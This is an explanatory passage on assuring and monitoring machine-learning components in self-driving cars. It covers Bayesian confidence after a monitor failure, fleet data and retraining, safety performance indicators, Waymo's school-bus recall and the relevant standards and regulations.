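A long clean record eventually ends. Salako and Muhammad calculate how much more evidence an assessor needs after one failure. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a few beliefs about the monitor and then takes the lowest confidence that is compatible with them. If *a* is the initial confidence that the monitor is good enough, the result has the form:

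lowest confidence = *a* × *L*good / (*a* × *L*good + (1 − *a*) × *L*bad)

*L*good is the smallest probability of the observed record if the monitor is good enough, and *L*bad is the largest probability of that record if it is not.

In their example, the assessor is initially 90% confident that the monitor makes no more than about one error in 9 billion decisions. The monitor then makes about 9 × 10¹¹ decisions without an error, which gives 95% confidence in an upper limit on its error rate. The next decision is wrong, and the confidence falls. How many further correct decisions would restore it depends on what the log contains and on what the assessor can rule out:

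| Type of failure in the log | Initial belief | Further correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Either of the two beliefs below | About 10¹⁰ |
| Known | Neither false alarms nor misses can be rarer than a stated minimum | About 10¹³ |
| Known | Only the total error rate has a minimum | No number is enough |

At ten decisions a second, one car would take 32 years to make 10¹⁰ decisions and 32,000 years to make 10¹³. These targets are illustrative, but the difference between the rows matters because the less detailed log leads to the more optimistic conclusion, even though the method is meant to be cautious.

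The last row shows why. If only the total error rate has a minimum, the assessor cannot rule out that all of a good monitor's errors are misses. Such a monitor has zero probability of producing a recorded false alarm, so *L*good is zero, and so is the lowest confidence, however many correct decisions follow. If the log records only "one failure", the assessor cannot tell whether it was a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad recommend that, in this case, the assessor calculate the confidence for every possible combination of false alarms and misses and use the lowest result.

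Their main calculation assumes that decisions are independent, but successive decisions on the same road are not. When they allowed for doubt about independence, a longer clean record at first increased the lowest confidence and later reduced it. An unreliable monitor can also have a long clean record if the car keeps driving in the same easy conditions. A clean record from many different roads and kinds of weather is therefore stronger evidence than the same number of decisions on one route. The evidence applies only to the version that the developers tested, because new training, a new threshold or a retrained controller that drives into different situations can change both error rates.

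## Fleet data, model updates and the duties set by standards and regulators

After the car has slowed down for a doubtful sign and finished its trip, its developers can check whether the monitor's alarm was correct and then change the classifier, the monitor or the conditions in which the car may drive. Any such change can mean that some of the safety evidence for the old version no longer applies. Standards and regulators therefore call for companies to keep monitoring their vehicles after release, though only some of these demands are legally binding.

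### From an alarm to a new release

Suppose the car in fog read a sign as 60 and its monitor raised an alarm. The car keeps its most recent sensor data in a buffer, where new data replaces the oldest. The alarm makes the software save part of the buffer, for example from ten seconds before the alarm to ten seconds after it. At 80 km/h, this clip covers 444 metres. If the sensors produce 33 gigabytes per kilometre, as in the project of Aslam and colleagues, the clip takes up about 15 gigabytes.

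A monitor with 45 false alarms an hour would save a quarter of the drive in this way. The fleet can reduce the load by first uploading a small summary with one or two images, the predicted label and the statistical distance. Engineers then request the full clip only for the events they want to study. The summary should include the versions of the classifier, the TSS and the threshold, because engineers need them to reproduce the alarm.

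Next, someone labels the clip. This is often easier than it was for the car, because the clip also contains later images. A sign that was a grey disc at 60 metres may be legible at 10 metres, and the labeller can apply the reading from the close image to the earlier ones. A map can also suggest a label, but a person should check any disagreement.

The label shows whether the classifier was wrong but not why. Naveed and colleagues list incorrect data formats, missing values and software bugs among the causes of failures in operation, as well as changes in the world. The right correction depends on the cause:

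| What the engineers find | What they should change |
|---|---|
| The ODD includes such fog, and the classifier misread the sign | Collect and label more foggy images, then retrain |
| The ODD includes such fog, and the classifier was right | Test it on more foggy signs before making the monitor more tolerant |
| The fog was thicker than the ODD allows | Improve the check that keeps the car out of such fog |
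| The lens was dirty | Clean it, and detect dirt earlier |
| A software update changed the image size | Repair the software |

Retraining in the last case would teach the network to live with a fault that may disappear again in the next update.

If the engineers do retrain, they also have to decide when to add the foggy images to the TSS. Suppose a share *m* of the stored "60" images shows fog, and the largest gap between the ECDFs of clear and foggy images is *D* for some feature. For a batch that consists entirely of foggy images, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is then:

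distance = (1 − *m*) × *D*

When the TSS contains no foggy images, *D* is 0.2, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.15, so the monitor raises an alarm. If 30% of the images in the TSS are foggy, *D* falls to 0.14 and the alarm stops, even if the classifier has not learned to read signs in fog. The engineers should therefore retrain the classifier first, measure its accuracy on foggy signs it has not seen, and add foggy images to the TSS only if that accuracy is high enough. They must then recompute the features, reset the threshold, and send the classifier, TSS and threshold to the fleet as one package, because a car that kept the old TSS would compare features from two different networks.

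A staged release limits the harm if the update contains a new fault. The developers can replay old recordings, run simulations and use shadow mode before they let a few cars act on the new version. How long this last stage should take depends on how far the cars drive in total each day. Suppose the update causes a dangerous error once every 10,000 kilometres and each car drives 200 kilometres a day. Ten cars would need 15 days to drive 30,000 kilometres, over which three errors are expected and the chance of at least one is about 95%. A hundred cars would need a day and a half, but would expose more people to the fault. These figures assume that the cars meet the conditions that trigger the fault, so a summer trial would miss a fault that appears only in snow, however many cars took part.

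### What a fleet that uploads only alarms will miss

If a fleet uploads data only after alarms, engineers can count the monitor's false alarms but not the errors it missed. Suppose the cars read a million signs and misread 2,000 of them. The monitor raises an alarm for 1,200 of the misread signs and for 20,000 of the correctly read ones. The engineers label all 21,200 alarms and find 1,200 errors. The other 800 errors are among the 978,800 readings that the cars did not upload, so the engineers would have received the same data if the monitor had missed no errors or 8,000. This is selection bias, because the engineers are evaluating the monitor using only the readings that triggered its alarm.

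The remedy is to also upload a random sample of the readings that raised no alarm. If the engineers label 10,000 of them, they should find about eight errors. Each labelled reading represents about 98 readings, so eight errors suggest roughly 780 misses in total. Because the count is so small, the 95% range for the total is wide, from about 340 to 1,540, which means the monitor detects between 44% and 78% of the errors. Labelling four times as many readings would roughly halve this range.

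Developers can get more from the same number of labels by sampling some conditions more heavily, such as night, rain or places where the classifier disagrees with the map. They then have to weight each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated misses = sum of 1/*p* over all the misses found

Here *p* is the probability that the car saved that reading. A miss in rain counts as 20 if the cars save one rainy reading in 20, and a miss in dry weather counts as 500 if they save one dry reading in 500. The random choice of which readings to save must not depend on the monitor's result, and *p* must never be zero. If the cars save nothing in tunnels, no weighting can account for misses there.

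Clips from alarms are good training material because they contain many difficult images. The random sample shows how the fleet is performing overall, but only as long as the developers don't train on it.

Retraining the classifier only on data that triggered alarms removes errors the monitor could detect and leaves the others, such as confidently confusing 80 and 60 speed-limit signs in good light. The classifier improves, but the monitor catches a smaller share of the errors that remain.

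### When a safer controller makes the vehicle less safe

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured such an effect in a simulated car. The study, from the University of Florence and City, University of London, concerns a common shortcut in safety arguments. Let coverage be the share of impending crashes that a monitor prevents. The accident rate is then:

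accidents per km = crashes per km without the monitor × (1 − coverage)

If coverage were a fixed property of the monitor, developers could measure it once and then test only the new controller after each update. Any reduction in the controller's crash rate would lower the whole car's crash rate by the same percentage.

The controller in the study was a single neural network that did everything from perception to steering and braking. It learned by trial and error in CARLA and was saved at five stages of training, called C1 to C5. The monitor contained no learned parts and stayed the same for all five versions. It used lidar, which the controller did not use, to track obstacles and estimate their relative speed, and it braked when the remaining distance became too short.

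The team combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random seeds, which gave 2,400 scenarios for each controller. Each drive ended at a crash or at the destination. They then replayed the drive with the monitor on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this restriction, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the two drives would not have been comparable.

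C5 crashed much less often than C2 when both drove without the monitor. With the monitor, it crashed more often at every level of traffic:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
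| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice the vehicles, C5 on its own had 26% fewer crashes than C2, but the complete car had 18% more. An engineer who had reused C2's coverage for C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual rate of 0.174.

A made-up example with similar numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose C2 causes 100 hazards over some distance. In 80 easy ones, the monitor has time to brake and prevents 90% of the crashes. In the other 20, an obstacle appears late and the monitor prevents only 20%. It therefore prevents 76 crashes, and 24 happen. Further training reduces the easy hazards to 30. If the hard ones stay at 20, coverage falls to 62%, but crashes also fall, to 19. If the new driving style raises the hard hazards to 28, coverage falls to 56% and crashes rise to about 25, even though C2 now causes only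 58 hazards.

A fall in coverage is therefore harmless if training only removes hazards, but the car becomes less safe if training also makes the hazards that the monitor handles badly more common. Terrosi and colleagues did not report crashes by type, so their data do not show which hazards became more common.

The controllers were far from ready for the road. Without the monitor, even C5 crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in default traffic. The experiment used only one training run and the tables have no confidence intervals, so the small difference in the first row may be chance. The complete car was safer with C5 than with C1, the least trained version, at every level of traffic. The team presents the result as proof that the effect can occur and draws no conclusion about how common it is in real vehicles.

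The restriction on braking also removed one way a monitor can do harm. On a real road, some false alarms could lead to rear-end collisions. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, and at ten steps a second even 0.5% means three a minute. A controller that learns bolder manoeuvres might trigger more false alarms, even if it would have completed the manoeuvres safely.

After every retraining, a fleet's developers have to test the new component and its monitor together and measure their joint accident rate, which is expensive. Testing each separately is not enough, even if the monitor's software has not changed.

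### Safety performance indicators

A safety case contains claims that developers supported with evidence before release, and fleet data can show whether those claims still hold. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement tied to such a claim, with a limit beyond which the claim no longer holds. The number of alarms per day is an SPI only if the safety case contains a claim that depends on it, for example that drivers will not start to ignore the alarms because there is at most one false alarm an hour.

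| Claim in the safety case | Measurement in the fleet | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects most misread speed limits | Misses found by random sampling | At least 90% detected |
| Cars rarely leave the tested scope | Share of driving time outside it | At most 5% |
| The car slows down in time after an alarm | Time from the alarm to the lower speed | At most 3 seconds in 99% of cases |

The second row refers to *q*. In the stop-sign example, a *q* of 5% gave a bound of about 5.3% on unsafe outcomes. If the fleet data show that *q* is really 8%, the bound rises to 8.3%. The claim has then failed, even without an accident, and the operator has to restrict where the cars drive, extend the tested scope or show that a higher bound is acceptable.

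A monitor must act within seconds to protect one car, whereas a safety performance indicator (SPI) may need weeks of data from many cars. Developers have to allow for chance when they interpret that data. If the safety case claims at most one event per 10,000 kilometres, the fleet should average no more than two in 20,000 kilometres. Six or more would occur less than 2% of the time if the claim were true, so six events are a good reason to investigate. Three events are not enough, because three or more could occur about a third of the time even if the claim were true.

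Some SPIs count harm after it has happened, and others count warning signs. A European Commission paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, calls these lagging and leading indicators. The Commission's researchers tested two leading indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision did so with 0.832. These values do not give a false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic, but they suggest that fleet operators can learn something from close encounters without waiting for collisions.

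### Waymo's school-bus recall

The public record of a Waymo recall shows how an operator can find and correct a fault, and how hard it is to know whether the correction worked. US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software already had a function that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software could then determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and should move. The existing function caused this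 behaviour only after the update changed its inputs, much as the unchanged monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' study became less effective when the controller changed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and drives on too early |
| October | Engineers study a rise in such events, find the cause and develop a change |
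| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | All affected cars receive the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the recall report for 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo says its field monitoring identified the event of 22 September, but that it only later recognised it as the first of the series. The report does not describe how the field monitoring works. Waymo finished updating its cars 56 days after that event. The updated software no longer prioritised staying out of a bus's way over waiting for it. Waymo knew of 12 citations, dated 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

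NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the record of the investigation, cites media reports as the reason for opening it. The agency followed up on 3 December with a formal request to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Cameras on school buses can provide further outside evidence by recording every car that passes an extended stop arm. These recordings do not depend on whether the passing car's software flags anything as unusual, so they can reveal events that a fleet's own triggers would miss.

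The problem continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an event in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The recall addressed a fault in the car's reasoning about priority vehicles, whereas here a person supplied wrong information. The software could therefore have passed a test for the old fault alone while the hazard remained.

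In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo reported that the fix was complete. The inquiry aims to establish why those incidents happened.

The number of incidents alone is not enough to judge how well the fix worked. Twelve citations in 51 days is about 1.6 a week. At that rate, there would have been a 4% chance of none in the next two weeks, so two weeks without citations would have been encouraging but would not have shown that the problem was gone. They would have been even weaker evidence during a school holiday. A suitable SPI would be illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses. The recall report gives the citations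 but not the encounters, so readers cannot calculate this rate before or after the fix.

Restricting where and when the cars drive is quicker than writing new software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. While Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement, all affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026. Such limits help only if the operator can tell in time when they apply.

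A restriction can also end too early or leave gaps. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). California's freeway ban followed in November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 30 November 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

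### What the voluntary standards ask

Three standards and one published method deal with learned components or automated vehicles in use. None is binding by itself, though a customer can require one in a contract and a company can use one to support its safety case.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality. It concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when a camera works poorly in low sun. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and development aims to make both the known and unknown hazardous groups small enough. Testing cannot find every unknown hazard, such as a sign misread in an unfamiliar kind of fog. The standard therefore calls for the manufacturer to keep collecting information from the field after release, assess any new risk and act on it.

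ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and has to review after three years. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the datasets as well as the model, and extends the safety work into operation. Under the specification, developers should look for changes that could invalidate their assurance argument and reassess a retrained model before releasing it. Looking for such changes comes closest to the purpose of a SafeML monitor, which detects one of them.

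UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety case of an autonomous product, makes safety performance indicators (SPIs) central to that case and expects the company to update the case with results from the field. The company chooses the indicators and their limits and has to defend its choices. An assessor can object that a fleet that uploads only alarms has no valid measurement of what its monitors miss.

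AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York. As Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe it, the method has six stages:

1. Define the system, environment and hazards for which the safety claims should hold.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the learned component.
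3. Show that the training and test data are suitable.
4. Show that the training process is suitable.
5. Verify the model on data it has not seen.
6. Show that the component will continue to meet the system's safety requirements once it is part of the operating vehicle.

Each stage has a template for part of the safety argument. Developers fill it in with their own evidence and state the assumptions and context in which the claim holds. Paterson and colleagues use road-sign recognition as their example and mention confusion between 30 and 60 mph signs.

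The stages form a loop. If verification reveals conditions in which the component fails, the developers may have to change the requirements in stage 2 and collect more data in stage 3. They can also return to earlier stages in response to evidence from the fleet. A batch distance far above normal suggests that the context from stage 1 no longer holds, and a missed error on familiar-looking data suggests a weakness in the data, the training or the verification. AMLAS is mainly for components trained on labelled data before deployment, so it suits a sign classifier that is updated occasionally better than one that keeps learning on the road.

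### What the law requires

The most important new rules come from the UN, whose vehicle forum approved them in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that there were two votes on identical rules because two treaties with different members are involved.

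Under the 1958 treaty, the rules will become UN Regulation No. 185. A vehicle approved in one member country can then be sold in the others without further checks. The regulation was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's parties on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The secretary of the UN working party expected the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

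The same rules form Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under the 1998 treaty, to which the United States belongs. The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly, but according to a notice in the Federal Register, each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of it into its own law. The notice lists a safety management system, a valid safety case and monitoring after deployment among the draft's contents.

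Both texts leave much of the method to the manufacturer. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft relies on a safety case and sets no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service and report certain safety-relevant events, which the rules call occurrences.

These duties are still developing. At a meeting in October 2026, the European Commission proposed measurable criteria for classes of occurrence, leading SPIs, and explicit feedback from findings to corrective action and to a review of the approval. Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision. Two authorities could therefore check the same duty in different ways.

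UN Regulation No. 157, an older and narrower rule on automated lane keeping, has been in force since 2021. It requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents, correct gaps they discover after vehicles are on the road, and report critical incidents to the approval authority.

The European Union's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 also sets binding rules for fully automated vehicles. It requires a safety management system and documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. Manufacturers must notify the authorities of safety-critical occurrences without delay and report regularly on how their vehicles perform in service.

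In the United States, the binding federal duties mainly concern defects and crashes. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and carry out a recall, as Waymo did. NHTSA's Standing General Order also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. One such report led to the investigation described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The order does not cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, and media reports prompted the investigation into that behavior.

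NHTSA's broader guidance on automated driving is voluntary. The agency is updating it and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, data monitoring and continuous safety monitoring among the possible chapters of the updated guidance. States can add binding conditions through their permits, as California did when it closed its freeways to Waymo.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is law, but its authorisation scheme depends on further regulations, which the government planned to complete in the second half of 2027. A company will be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and regulations can oblige this company to share safety data. The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform on the road and publish yearly reports.

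| Document | Status in December 2026 | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Look for new hazards in the field and act on them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Check whether the assurance argument for the AI still holds |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Compare SPIs with the claims in the safety case |
| AMLAS | Voluntary method | Show that the component remains safe in the deployed system |
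| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | Monitor vehicles and report occurrences |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Established, but needs national law | The same |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding where countries apply it | Monitor and report incidents with lane keeping |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | Report occurrences, and manage safety over the system's lifetime |
| US defect law and crash-reporting order | Binding | Report defects and certain crashes |
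| NHTSA guidance | Voluntary, under revision | Possible chapters on monitoring and safety cases |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, but not yet fully in operation | Government monitoring, and data from responsible companies |

None of these documents prescribes a statistical distance for a learned component or an alarm threshold for its monitor. The numerical limits under discussion at the UN concern other things, such as the change in speed that makes a collision reportable. A UN group is writing a reference document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs expects to reach the vehicle forum in June 2027.

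A manufacturer may therefore use SafeML, another monitor or several together. If its safety case relies on a Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold of 0.15, for example, the manufacturer itself has to justify that number.
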